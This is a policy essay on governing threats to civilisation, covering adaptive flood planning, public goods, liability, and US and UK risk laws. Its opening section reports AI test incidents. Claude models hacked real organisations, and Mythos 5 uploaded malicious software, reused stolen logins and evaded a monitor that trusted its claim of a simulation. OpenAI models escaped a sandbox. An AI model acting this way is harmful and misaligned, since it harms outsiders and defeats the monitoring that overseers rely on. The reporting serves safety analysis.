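Loss of control is a different danger because the harm comes from a system doing things its users don't want. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses another case, in which the UK AI Security Institute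 deliberately gave a Claude model internet access and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic added a fourth incident of its own and examined the causes. In each test, the model had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. It was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

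In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the malicious software, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that the internet was real.

In July, Anthropic treated the first three incidents as mainly operational failures, because the models appeared to mistake the real internet for part of the exercise. Its researchers then restarted Mythos 5 from points in the record and gave it clearer signs that the targets were real. The model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in a biased way and pursued its task recklessly.

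The Mythos 5 incident is the kind of partial failure that regulators of chemical plants learn from. Anthropic added similar situations to its tests, tightened its monitoring and set new requirements for outside testers. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

The lessons are less secure than those from an explosion, because a model may behave differently when it treats the situation as a test. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so nobody knows how well the results apply to real systems. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the target was not real. The company's earlier tests had not revealed misbehaviour this severe,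 and its researchers could not find a single root cause. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, although METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed to investigate.

The incidents also do not establish the probability of catastrophe. The company's first search found three of them among about 141,000 test records, but the models were instructed to hack something and lacked the safeguards of the public versions. None of the four incidents involved goals beyond the assigned task or cooperation between models. The incidents are direct evidence that capable AI systems can harm outsiders without anyone intending it, but how likely such failures are to grow into a threat to civilisation remains a matter of judgement.

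### Planning for several futures

Planners have three main tools for decisions under deep uncertainty. Scenarios describe several plausible futures, including unlikely but severe ones. Robust choice means looking for an option that works acceptably in all of them, even if it is not the best in any. An adaptive plan begins with a few steps, keeps other options open, and specifies in advance what would trigger the next step.

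Suppose a city can build a low sea wall, a high one, or a low one with foundations strong enough to support a higher wall later. The costs below are invented and include damage and rebuilding.

| Option | Sea rises a little | Sea rises a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Low wall | £1 billion | £6 billion |
| High wall | £3 billion | £3 billion |
| Low wall with strong foundations | £1.5 billion | £3.5 billion |

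The strong foundations are never the cheapest choice, but they cost at most £0.5 billion more than the cheapest. The low wall could cost £3 billion more than necessary and the high wall £2 billion more. The strong foundations also have the lowest expected cost if the chance of a large rise is between 17% and 75%. Experts therefore only have to agree that the probability lies in that range. If some of them put it at 1%, their disagreement affects which option to choose.

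The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates in use since the 1980s, protects central London against North Sea storm surges. In 2002 the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, began planning London's flood defences for the rest of the century. Its scientists could not give reliable probabilities for extreme water levels because they did not know how ice sheets and Atlantic storms would respond to warming.

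The planners began with the defences and worked back to the climate, as Reeder and Ranger, in *How do you adapt in an uncertain world?*, explain:

1. They identified the water levels at which each part of the system would stop giving enough protection.
2. They listed measures that could deal with each of these thresholds, such as higher walls, flood storage or a new barrier.
3. They arranged the measures into alternative routes through the century.
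4. They compared the routes under the most likely rise and checked how the results changed if the water rose faster.
5. They chose a preferred route and decided what to monitor, so that later officials could speed up, slow down or switch.

The most likely rise in extreme water levels by 2100 was 90 cm, but the planners also tested an extreme scenario, which they first set at 4.2 m and lowered to 2.7 m after further research. According to Reeder and Ranger, this large revision did not change the near-term recommendations. The planners also found that their approach had a limit, since a 5 m rise in sea level would make it difficult to protect London in its current form and people might have to abandon some areas.

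The plan has since changed as its designers intended. The Agency checks indicators such as the condition of the defences and the rate of sea level rise every five years and updates the plan every ten, as its *Taking an adaptive approach* explains. Its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* records the results of the first full review. The Agency brought forward the deadlines for raising the defences upstream of the Barrier, from 2065 to 2050, and for choosing the Barrier's successor, from 2050 to 2040. It also kept every option open because their costs and benefits had become more similar. The next monitoring review is already out, and the Agency added a summary of it to its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023) in August 2026.

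The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven options, four of which have very similar balances of costs and benefits. Keeping the options open costs money, because until the Agency chooses, it needs rights to land for all of them in an estuary where demand for land is very high. The document also explains that if climate projections change, the deadlines may move but the required heights of the walls will not. The Agency therefore does not have to predict when the sea will reach a given level, as long as it notices the rise early enough to build.

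That condition limits the method's use against threats to civilisation. The Agency has allowed 30 years between choosing a new barrier and needing it to work, which is realistic because the sea rises slowly. Governments would also have time to act if astronomers found an asteroid decades before impact. But a released virus might leave only weeks, while a vaccine takes months. In such cases, governments have to have laboratories, stockpiles and powers to act in place before any trigger is reached, because waiting for more information could use up the time they need.

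AI poses a further problem because test results may be a less reliable warning than readings from a water gauge on the Thames. An AI system may behave differently outside tests, so regulators cannot safely wait for a bad result before they take precautions. They could instead base extra safeguards on what a system can do, which is easier to observe than what it would choose to do, though still not certain.

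### Whether "risk" is the wrong idea

Some researchers think better methods will not be enough. Hanger-Kopp and Handmer argue in *The need for a new narrative* that the concept of risk itself may mislead people about systemic and existential threats. Merchants and insurers developed the concept to share losses such as burned houses and sunken ships. Later experts made it more precise, but mostly for dangers with clear limits and a good record of past cases. When it is applied to threats that have neither clear limits nor such a record, it can produce numbers that look more reliable than they are.

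They also doubt that better measurement leads to action. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change called for urgent cuts in emissions in 1990, and governments were still arguing three decades later despite an enormous scientific effort. They suspect that in some environmental cases, risk assessments do little more than justify decisions officials have already made.

Even specialists can mean different things by "risk". In a European research project on climate policy, some researchers used "policy risk" for obstacles that might stop a policy from working, while others used it for harm the policy might cause.

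Hanger-Kopp and Handmer consider creating a new international standard for global risks or, more radically, replacing the word "risk". They also suggest giving more weight to stories and other qualitative methods, and using precaution and fixed limits instead of formal calculations. Their most far-reaching claim is that existential risks "cannot, by definition, be traded off against other objectives", because any trade-off means accepting some possibility of extinction.

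A definition can't remove the trade-off. Governments have limited money and staff, and whatever they spend on preventing one catastrophe can't go towards preventing another or treating the sick. Refusing every such exchange would leave no money for anything else, as would the strict ranking of futures that Renn and colleagues describe. Hanger-Kopp and Handmer acknowledge that societies already trade the future against business as usual. Calling this something else would make it harder to see how much danger people were accepting.

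Regulators can use the word "risk" without claiming false precision. RAND's assessment uses it throughout without making probabilities its main result, and its summary of the six threats gives no figure for pandemics or AI. The ordinary risk calculation also works reasonably well for asteroids. The slow response to climate change is weak evidence against the concept of risk, because governments may understand a danger and still prefer that someone else pay to reduce it.

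The criticism is more convincing when it concerns particular methods. A table that gives the probability of an engineered pandemic to two decimal places would mislead its readers, and a limit may be more useful than an average when nobody knows how likely the worst outcome is. But regulators can avoid false precision and set limits without giving up the concept of risk. The Thames plan already combines scenarios for the sea level, fixed heights for the walls, and a comparison of costs and benefits to choose between the routes.

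## Why governments and markets underprovide protection

Regulators can have good methods for dealing with a threat and still lack the money or authority to use them. Shulman and Thornley calculated that the benefits to the US alone would justify the cost of a large package of measures against catastrophe, yet governments spend only a small fraction of what it would cost. One reason is that officials overlook some dangers or no agency is responsible for them, which a new legal category could change. Another is that whoever pays for protection gets only part of the benefit, and reclassifying the risk would not alter that.

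### Protection that everyone shares

Suppose a programme to prevent pandemics costs $10 billion and cuts the expected harm worldwide by $100 billion. A country that would suffer 4% of that harm gains $4 billion, so it would lose $6 billion by paying for the programme alone. Economists call this kind of protection a global public good, because nobody can keep other countries from benefiting and their benefit takes nothing away from the country that paid.

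A country gains from paying the full cost only if its share of the benefit is larger than the cost divided by the total benefit, which is 10% here. The US produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it would also suffer a quarter of the harm, its benefit would be $25 billion, and it could sensibly pay the full cost. Even a small country can gain from funding a very cheap programme alone.

Sharing the cost is fairer but harder to sustain. Suppose 25 countries, each with 4% of the harm, pay $400 million each. If one stops paying, the programme shrinks by 4% and prevents $4 billion less harm, but only $160 million of that loss falls on the country that left. Leaving makes it $240 million better off, whatever the others do. If all 25 stop paying for this reason, there is no programme, and each loses the $3.6 billion it would have gained if they had all paid.

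Underprovision is worse for some threats than for others. One rich country can deflect an asteroid for everyone, and NASA already funds much of the search for them. Limiting climate change depends on total greenhouse gas emissions across countries, so each government can leave the cuts to others. Protection against laboratory accidents depends on the least careful country, so richer countries may do best to pay for that country's safety equipment.

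Treaties can help, but countries are free not to join them. Fisher and Sandberg (2022), in *A safe governance space for humanity*, cite the political scientist Arild Underdal's "Law of the Least Ambitious Programme", by which the least enthusiastic party tends to limit what everyone does together. The Paris Agreement on climate change is an example. According to Rhodes and Kemp in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, negotiators weakened it so that the US could join without a Senate vote. The only binding duty it added to the existing UN climate treaty was to submit a new pledge every five years.

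The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, worked much better. It restricts trade in ozone-depleting substances with countries outside the treaty, so countries that stay out lose access to that trade. Use of these substances has fallen, and the ozone hole has begun to shrink. A few companies made most of the chemicals and could develop substitutes, which helped. Governments achieved this by changing what each country stood to gain from joining, without a legal category for threats to civilisation.

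### Losses too large for courts and insurers

Within one country, the law can make whoever creates a danger pay for the damage. That gives a company a reason to be careful, but only up to the value of what it owns.

Suppose a laboratory company worth $100 million has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of starting a pandemic that would cost the world $10 trillion. The expected damage is $100 million a year. But the company can lose no more than $100 million in court, so its expected loss is only $1,000 a year. A precaution that halved the risk would be worth $50 million a year to the world and $500 a year to the company.

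The threat of a lawsuit is even weaker than this suggests, because victims would have to prove where the virus came from, and experts still disagree about whether Covid-19 began in a laboratory. There might also be no courts to hear the case if civilisation collapsed.

Governments often require companies that couldn't pay for the damage they might cause to buy insurance. The insurer has more money and a reason to inspect the premises. Insurance fails for a global catastrophe because the claims would all arrive at once. If a disaster costing $100 trillion had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, a fair premium for the whole world would be $100 billion a year. After 50 years, insurers would have collected $5 trillion, enough to pay a twentieth of the claims. They would also have invested much of that money in shares, bonds and property, which would lose value in the same disaster. An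 insurer can protect itself by capping what it will pay, but then the premium reflects only the capped loss and gives the company little reason to prevent a larger one.

A government could instead tax the company for the expected harm it could never pay for. Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, review proposals of this kind for dangerous research. In the laboratory example, the tax would be almost $100 million a year, as much as the company is worth, so the work would continue only if somebody valued it very highly. If the chance of a pandemic were 1 in 10 million, the tax would be $1 million. Nobody knows the probability that precisely, so officials could set the tax far too high or far too low. The research can also do harm long after the laboratory has closed, for example through a published method for making a deadly virus.

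Licences are more practical because regulators can require good containment without putting a price on a pandemic. A legal category could list the activities that need a licence and set minimum insurance for them. It could not make the insurance pool big enough and would do little about nuclear weapons, which belong to governments. Strict rules in one country may also drive work abroad, as the director of a non-governmental organisation told Nathan and Hyams.

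### Costs now, benefits that nobody sees

Governments could pay for protection directly, but the politicians who decide on it may leave office long before it is needed. If the yearly chance of a severe pandemic is 1%, there is a 95% chance that none will occur during a five-year term, even if the government does nothing. A programme that halved the risk would raise this to 97.5%, preventing a pandemic in only about one term in 40. Voters would see the programme's cost in every budget but would have no way of knowing in which term it had prevented a pandemic.

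Nathan and Hyams looked for evidence of such pressures by interviewing 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy. Some were civil servants for the British government, the US Congress, the UN or the European Commission, and others worked for companies or civil society groups. The researchers began with trusted contacts and relevant organisations, then asked for introductions to others. The interviews took place between late 2019 and 2020, lasted 30 to 80 minutes, and covered dangers over the next 50 to 100 years and how well governments were handling them. The researchers then searched the transcripts for recurring themes.

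This method gave access to some very senior people, but 16 interviewees found largely through contacts cannot represent policymakers in general. Some of them did not work directly on catastrophic threats. The interviews are better evidence of how people in government see the obstacles than of how common those obstacles are.

Interviewees from different fields doubted that existing arrangements would cope with a catastrophe. An epidemiologist who had advised governments said public health agencies struggled to get steady funding because others saw emergencies as unpredictable and exceptional. An intergovernmental official said staff at the World Bank and the World Health Organization responded to member states' instructions, the 24-hour news cycle and competition with other agencies for budgets.

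A former government researcher gave a more sympathetic explanation, comparing lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs". If lawmakers are short of time, a legal duty to report on long-term threats every few years could help by bringing the subject to their attention. It will help much less if they expect voters to punish them for spending money on protection.

Once a policy has staff and a budget, however, reluctance to change things can protect it. One interviewee explained the International Health Regulations in this way; governments might never have agreed to them if they had thought only of their immediate interests. A new category could therefore have a lasting effect if lawmakers created it after a disaster, while the public still wanted action, though they could later abolish it or leave it unfunded.

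Others have proposed officials who would speak for people not yet born. Supporters of an ombudsman for future generations failed to get one created at a UN conference in 2012. The interviewees did not bring up such institutions unprompted and often placed more hope in scientists, research funders and professional standards. Nathan and Hyams argue that anyone who proposes such officials must explain how the officials would overcome the political pressures that cause the neglect.

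### Dangers that nobody remembers

People often manage shared resources badly. In the "tragedy of the commons", each fishing crew profits from catching more until there are too few fish for anyone. But crews can see their catches shrinking and may learn to agree on limits. Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, describes a different problem, in which people misjudge and mismanage catastrophes that are too rare to learn from. Wiener identifies three causes:

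- **Unavailable memories.** People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can recall an example. A recent flood makes flooding seem likely, but nobody can remember the end of civilisation.
- **Numbness to mass death.** Concern does not rise in proportion to the number of victims. A billion deaths may feel little worse than a million.
- **Weak deterrence.** The threat of punishment has less force if a disaster would ruin the offender anyway or destroy the institutions that would impose the penalty.

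The public often worries more than experts about familiar dangers. Wiener expects the reverse for rare catastrophes, so regulators would have to act without much public demand.

The interviews give this account limited support. In late 2019, the epidemiologist predicted that the world would take pandemic preparation seriously only after a disaster, as the US had done with terrorism after the September 2001 attacks. Covid-19 spread around the world within months. But Nathan and Hyams recorded no new obstacles at the individual level. Interviewees mostly blamed the way organisations work and competition between countries.

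That does not refute Wiener, because people rarely notice their own biases, and specialists in AI and biotechnology are among the experts Wiener expects to be worried. But it still suggests that persuading officials may not be enough. Nathan and Hyams point to climate policy, where many senior decision-makers have accepted the science for years without acting decisively.

Wiener also argues that the best reason for precaution is that we can't learn from experience, rather than that we are uncertain. That makes the case for precaution stronger with engineered germs than with asteroids. But precautions can be dangerous too. Fisher and Sandberg cite research suggesting that countries that suspended AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine over safety concerns may have caused more deaths than they prevented. A body that dealt only with vaccine safety could easily make that mistake.

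Some of the neglect comes from the scales officials use to rate damage and probability. In *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, Pamlin and Armstrong describe a Swedish national risk assessment whose top class for damage begins at just over 50 deaths, so a large factory fire and the death of half of humanity would both count as "very large". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) calls an outcome "very unlikely" if its probability is at most 10%, but few people would call a plane crash "very unlikely" if it had a 10% chance of happening.

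Assessments also differ in their wording. If the danger is constant, a 10% chance over a century is about 0.1% a year, which is rated "average" on the Swedish scale. A new category could solve this problem with little effort by requiring scales that distinguish a factory fire from a global catastrophe and give probabilities as numbers.

The name of the category would also matter. One interviewee said that talk of global catastrophic risk "scares" senior leaders and suggested "tail end risk mitigation" instead. Another hoped that in a few years people could mention such risks to a general without sounding like a "doomsday prepper". Nathan and Hyams conclude that familiar terms may work better with officials, while the more alarming term may help raise public awareness.

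One interviewee helped a congressional staff member change a few words in a directive, which led to significant spending on research into the ethics of one such risk, even though the member of Congress had little interest in the subject. This suggests that the neglect can be easy to correct, but a policy won this way has few defenders if someone later tries to remove it.

### Separate bodies for connected dangers

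Even an official who takes these threats seriously may not be responsible for dealing with them. In 2019, Rhodes and Kemp mapped the international rules for global catastrophic risks, counting any danger that could plausibly kill at least a tenth of humanity. They found clusters of treaties on some threats and very little on others.

| Threat | Main international arrangements in 2019 | Main gap |
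|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Treaties on arms reduction, testing and the spread of weapons; inspections | Little sign of disarmament; little planning for the aftermath |
| Biological and chemical weapons | A convention banning each | No inspections for biological weapons |
| Pandemics | Health regulations, disease monitoring | Many countries unable to contain an outbreak |
| Climate change | UN treaty, Kyoto Protocol, Paris Agreement | No plan for tipping points or extreme warming |
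| Asteroids | UN space committee, warning network | Little planning for an impact |
| Supervolcanoes | Networks of scientists | No global body responsible for the risk |
| Cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight | Non-binding decisions | No binding rules on when to allow it |
| AI | Voluntary principles, company policies | No binding rules on human-level AI, cyberwar or autonomous weapons |

The effort put into protection does not match the danger. Supereruptions are much more frequent than catastrophic asteroid impacts, yet international arrangements for dealing with asteroids are better. This is partly reasonable because people may be able to deflect an asteroid but cannot stop an eruption, but they could prepare to grow food after either disaster.

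Nobody has clear responsibility for that preparation. Rhodes and Kemp found that dealing with the aftermath of an asteroid strike, nuclear war or supervolcanic eruption would largely depend on general disaster services. But the UN's disaster office and the agreement that guides it focus mainly on smaller natural hazards. A legal category could make one body responsible for feeding people after any disaster that blocked the sun.

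Threats can also interact. *Interplanetary risk regulation*, an article about dangers in space, distinguishes tragedies of the commons and the uncommons from "tragedies of complexity", in which regulators have to weigh one risk against another. An example on Earth is reflecting sunlight to cool the planet, which might limit climate change but would create new dangers if countries disagreed about it or stopped it suddenly. A 1976 treaty covers only military and other hostile uses of such techniques. In 2010, members of the UN biodiversity convention called for a pause on large-scale projects, but the decision is not binding and the US does not belong to the convention. Each agreement covers part of the problem, and neither gives anyone the authority to decide whether the cooling should go ahead.

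A clear legal status does not guarantee resources. The chemical and biological weapons conventions each ban a whole class of weapons. In 2019 the organisation that oversees the chemical ban had about 500 staff and a yearly budget of around €70 million, while the biological convention had a support unit of three people. Negotiations on inspections for biological weapons had failed in the early 2000s. Engineered germs are the more plausible threat to civilisation, and a weak legal category cannot explain the shortage of staff.

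Rhodes and Kemp relied on their own judgement to identify the gaps and did not measure how much each treaty reduced the danger. They also warn that adding more bodies has drawbacks, because existing organisations are short of money, poorer countries struggle to attend all the meetings, and overlapping rules can contradict each other.

### Neglect and conflicts of interest

Nathan and Hyams divide these failures into two groups. In some cases, people neglect a threat because they are busy, lack a shared vocabulary or assume that somebody else is dealing with it. In others, powerful governments or companies would lose something if policy changed.

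Divided mandates, poor scales and much of Wiener's "tragedy of the uncommons" are largely problems of classification, and a law that named the threats and a responsible body could reduce them. Free riding between countries and companies' inability to pay for the damage they might cause are problems of incentives, which need trade penalties, taxes, licences or shared funding.

A separate category of risk would only partly solve the problem of short terms of office. It can get a minister to read a report on pandemics, but it can't make protection popular. Political incentives may also help explain why no one is responsible for some threats, since politicians who find a threat inconvenient have a reason to leave it that way. Those politicians would probably resist creating the category, or define it so narrowly that they had to do nothing.

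### Proposals for new international bodies

Pamlin and Armstrong suggested exploring a Global Risk Organisation to coordinate efforts to estimate probabilities, run early-warning systems, find solutions and develop the law. It would also study how the threats affect each other. They proposed starting with a centre that gathered knowledge and developed proposals but had no power to carry them out.

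The proposed early-warning systems would collect data useful for several threats at once. They would flag physical changes such as rising temperatures, as well as laws, investments and political decisions likely to raise or lower the probability of a catastrophe. A separate indicator within the UN would track the overall danger and show who was adding to it, who would suffer and who would benefit.

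Such a centre could fix much of the neglect. It would ensure that somebody at least studied the threats without an owner, and it could apply the same scales to all of them. It would do less to change incentives. The IPCC has informed governments about climate change for decades, but Rhodes and Kemp found in 2019 that policies were not on course to prevent dangerous warming. If an indicator embarrassed governments, they might also be tempted to improve the score instead of reducing the danger, for example by reporting fewer laboratory accidents. Fisher and Sandberg call this Goodhart's law, meaning that a measure can lose its value once officials make it a target.

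Rhodes and Kemp propose "tail risk treaties", under which countries would agree in advance to act quickly once a warning sign appeared. This could make agreement easier, because governments would sign before they knew when their obligations would take effect. But a country could still refuse to act when the sign appeared, so the treaty would need penalties at least as strong as those of the Montreal Protocol.

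Fisher and Sandberg begin with the nature of the threats. They describe both the world and the dangers to it as complex adaptive networks, in which many parts react to each other without central control and a small change can spread through the whole. They argue that governing such dangers requires at least five things:

- recognition that certainty and complete control are impossible
- flexible and rapid decisions
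- monitoring that leads directly to action
- cooperation between individuals, groups and countries
- investment in resilience before a disaster

Fisher and Sandberg compared 14 proposals from earlier research against these five conditions. Of the three that met them all, they considered adaptive policies the most promising. Another closely resembles the method behind London's flood plan. Fisher and Sandberg knew of no existing system of government that met all five conditions.

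The list is more useful as a checklist than as a design for an institution. The proposals that scored best are ways of planning, and they don't specify who would have the authority to act or who would pay. London's plan works partly because one national agency leads it. Requiring countries to cooperate restates the public goods problem without solving it. Fisher and Sandberg suggest that the hardest task may be persuading leaders to invest in advance.

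Fisher and Sandberg also disagree with Adriana Abdenur, an adviser to the UN, who wants to strengthen existing institutions before creating new ones. They call this approach "ill-conceived in principle and dangerous in practice". They argue that bodies such as the UN Security Council suit problems with clear causes and predictable effects, and that threats to civilisation have neither.

Their criticism is strongest for dangers that move quickly, such as a released virus, because countries may need weeks to agree on a statement. Abdenur's case is stronger for slower problems. The biological weapons convention needs inspectors and staff more than it needs a new theory of government, and the Montreal Protocol succeeded as a fairly conventional treaty. A new organisation would also have to get its powers from the governments that limit existing organisations. If it were strong enough to overrule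 them, many people would reasonably fear how it might use that power in an emergency.

The centre for gathering knowledge avoids most of these difficulties because it is cheap and has no power over anyone. If it cost $50 million a year and reduced the expected harm worldwide by more than $1.25 billion a year, a country that would suffer 4% of the harm from a global catastrophe could pay for it alone and still benefit. That reduction would depend on governments acting on the centre's advice.

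## Laws and registers that cover threats to civilisation

In December 2022, the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of a much larger defence law. The Act made threats to civilisation a separate legal category and made two officials responsible for assessing them and planning for the aftermath. The UK instead ranks national emergencies, from rail accidents to pandemics, on one scale. The UN has published a list of hazards that could grow into global catastrophes, but it creates no duties.

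### What the American law requires

The U.S. Code defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization" worldwide. It defines an existential risk only as the potential for human extinction. A collapse from which the survivors never recovered would therefore be catastrophic but not existential, whereas Pamlin and Armstrong put it in the same class as extinction. The difference has little practical effect, because the law requires the same assessment for both kinds of risk.

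The law defines a "threat" more loosely, as anything that may cause systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure, or significant harm to civilisation. Infrastructure failure alone is enough, so a long blackout across the US could qualify even if no other country were affected. The first version of the bill, the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), was stricter and required harm to civilisation on a global scale or human extinction. Neither version sets a number of deaths or a level of damage. This matters little while the law requires only reports and plans, but a law that restricted companies would need a more precise definition.

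The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which leads the federal response to disasters, must coordinate the assessment. They work with senior representatives from across the government, including the president's national security adviser, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, NASA and the Geological Survey. The Secretary must also consult experts on each type of threat named in the law.

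The first report was due by 23 December 2023, and another is due every ten years. Each report goes to four committees of Congress and must include:

- expert estimates of the combined risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences given separately
- estimates for the most worrying individual threats, where these are "reasonably feasible and credible"
- a full list of possible threats, even very unlikely ones
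- a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall significantly in the next ten years, and why
- an explanation of what makes the risk hard to assess, and recommendations for new laws

The Act also requires the Secretary to add an annex on meeting civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe to each of the operational plans that set out how federal departments work together. In the Senate's first version, these needs were food, water, shelter, basic communications and public safety. The annexes must explain what the government would do if several layers of infrastructure were out of action for a long time. They must also cover warnings to the public, supplies of essential goods and help from allied countries.

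All these duties fall on the government. They do not require a laboratory that works with dangerous viruses to tell FEMA anything, or the armed forces to change how they handle nuclear weapons. The American category only changes what officials have to write, and its assessment and planning provisions do not require anyone to make a catastrophe less likely. Britain's category for the most dangerous chemical sites, by contrast, puts duties on the sites' operators.

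The Senate's first version told the president to set up a standing committee of senior officials within 90 days, with a presidential representative as one of its two chairs. It also required a review of early-warning systems and intelligence gathering, and a report on whether the government could keep working after a global catastrophe, with a proposed budget. A Senate committee struck this text in December 2022. The final law has officials coordinate without a standing committee, and its list of what the assessment must contain omits the early-warning review. It also drops the Director of National Intelligence from the officials it names.

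### What happened under the Act

RAND researchers wrote the first assessment, which the Department of Homeland Security published about ten months late. They gave no figure for pandemics or AI, so nobody could calculate the combined risk over 30 years, the first item on the law's list of requirements. Congress had allowed the assessment to omit estimates for individual threats, but not the total. However, the law may be at fault for requiring a figure that experts could not honestly supply.

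The next report is due in December 2033. Ten years is a reasonable interval for supervolcanoes, since neither the danger nor the evidence changes quickly. But it is far too long for AI, since most of the incidents in which AI systems have harmed outsiders happened after RAND's literature search. The department could update the assessment sooner, but the law does not require it to.

It is unclear whether the department has written the annexes on basic needs. The Senate's first version gave the president a year to produce a similar strategy, but the provision requiring the annexes sets no deadline.

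FEMA is also in a weak position to carry out such plans. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, reported in *FEMA Workforce* (2026) that FEMA rescinded its strategic plan in 2025, leaving it without clear goals to base its staffing on. More than 4,300 employees left in the 2025 financial year, 55% more than the year before. The agency cut staff without first working out how many it needed. Between January 2025 and July 2026 it had four acting heads and no Senate-confirmed head, although the Act gives that position a central role.

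GAO found that only 4% of FEMA's main field workforce was free to deploy after two hurricanes struck less than two weeks apart in autumn 2024, before the recent departures. Even with a good plan, a disaster that hit most states at once would need many more people than FEMA has. GAO was examining FEMA's work on ordinary disasters, so its findings do not show whether the annexes exist.

President Trump's council on reforming FEMA issued its final recommendations in May 2026, and Congress is considering a separate reform bill. The Congressional Research Service reports that both proposals would give states more of the work. This might suit a flood in one state, because its neighbours can send help. But the 2022 Act concerns incidents that may quickly exhaust state and local resources, and people would then depend more on federal help.

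### One scale for British emergencies

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, is the public version of a classified assessment. It covers 95 risks, made up of 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). The risks include terrorism, cyber attacks, floods, industrial accidents, diseases and wars. Defence Online (2026) reported that seven are new, including interference in elections and other democratic processes, and cyber attacks on water supplies and police systems.

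For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely ones. They then score its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. They assess likelihood over the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, but only two years for deliberate attacks, because attackers can change their plans quickly. The impact score covers seven kinds of harm, including damage to essential services, the economy and the environment. The table combines the likelihood scale with two of the impact scales in the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025).

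| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Each step on the scale for deaths is about five times the last, but the scale stops at 1,000. At that rate, it would need 11 classes to cover the whole British population and 14 to cover everyone on Earth. The 2026 pandemic scenario assumes that up to half the population, or about 35 million people, falls ill. A pandemic that killed one in 1,000 of them, or 35,000 people, would score 5. So would one that killed one in ten, or 3.5 million, even though the country might then struggle to keep its power stations and food supply running.

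The register helps officials decide which emergencies need detailed plans. A top class without an upper limit is adequate for this, because any emergency that kills more than 1,000 people clearly needs such a plan. The departments that write the plans can use the full scenario instead of the score. But officials can't tell from the score whether one "catastrophic" risk deserves far more money than another. In the 2026 edition, the failure of the national power grid and the loss of drinking water have the same impact score as a pandemic.

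The scores also mainly measure harm within the UK. In the 2025 edition, a nuclear miscalculation that did not involve the UK or its allies scored 4 for impact, one step below a national power failure. A British register therefore gives little weight to most deaths from a nuclear war elsewhere.

Older guidance for the UK's classified risk assessment, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), generally excluded any risk with a yearly chance below 1 in 100,000. (The guidance converts this to 0.00001%, but the correct figure is 0.001%.) Officials could also leave out a risk if they had too little evidence to assess it, or if a more likely risk would have similar effects. The current rules may differ. RAND's estimate of the yearly chance of an impact by an asteroid 3 km across is one-hundredth of the old threshold, too low to include under those rules. *What could go wrong?* compared national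 assessments and found that the UK covered most of the main global threats but not asteroids and comets, whereas Switzerland covered those too.

The government defends its selective approach by arguing that different emergencies often have the same effects. A hospital needs a backup generator whether a storm or a cyber attack cuts off its electricity. This argument works well for emergencies of similar size, but less well when an extreme disaster requires measures that a moderate one does not. For example, Britain can deal with a poor harvest by importing more food, but that would fail if smoke or volcanic dust ruined harvests everywhere.

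Covid-19 showed that ranking a risk high on the register does not ensure good preparation. British governments had long treated a pandemic as one of the most serious risks, but until 2023 they based the planning scenario on an illness like influenza. The 2017 edition put the expected death toll from other new infectious diseases at up to 100. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the UK. In the foreword to the 2025 edition, the minister responsible for resilience admitted that the country had not been as prepared as it should have been.

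### Slow risks and the place of AI

Until 2020 the register also included dangers that build up gradually, such as climate change and resistance to antibiotics. The UK government calls these chronic risks and now covers them in a separate document, the *Chronic risks analysis* (2025). It covers 26 of them under seven themes, including the loss of species, disinformation and dependence on global supply chains. Officials decided that the usual scores for probability and impact worked badly for these risks, so they used methods for exploring possible futures and the links between risks.

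Separating chronic risks from sudden ones is practical, because climate policy needs decades of changes to energy, farming and building, which an emergency team can do little about. But officials who study the two kinds of risk separately may miss how they combine, so the government now requires whoever is responsible for a sudden risk to show how chronic risks could make it worse. For example, a pandemic would kill more people if antibiotics no longer worked against the bacterial infections that often follow a viral infection.

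AI fits the register's categories poorly. In February 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister, Dan Jarvis, answered that the 2025 edition referred to AI as a chronic risk, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The guide to the 2026 edition describes AI mainly as something that worsens other risks, such as cyber attacks, and loss of control is not among the new risks it discusses.

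AI may well change jobs and public trust slowly, so it makes sense to treat those effects as chronic. But an AI system could break into important networks within hours, and some have already done this to companies on a small scale. The British system responds to chronic risks mainly by changing policy, and to sudden ones with emergency plans. Officials could plan for a large AI incident without agreeing on how likely it is or whether it could threaten civilisation.

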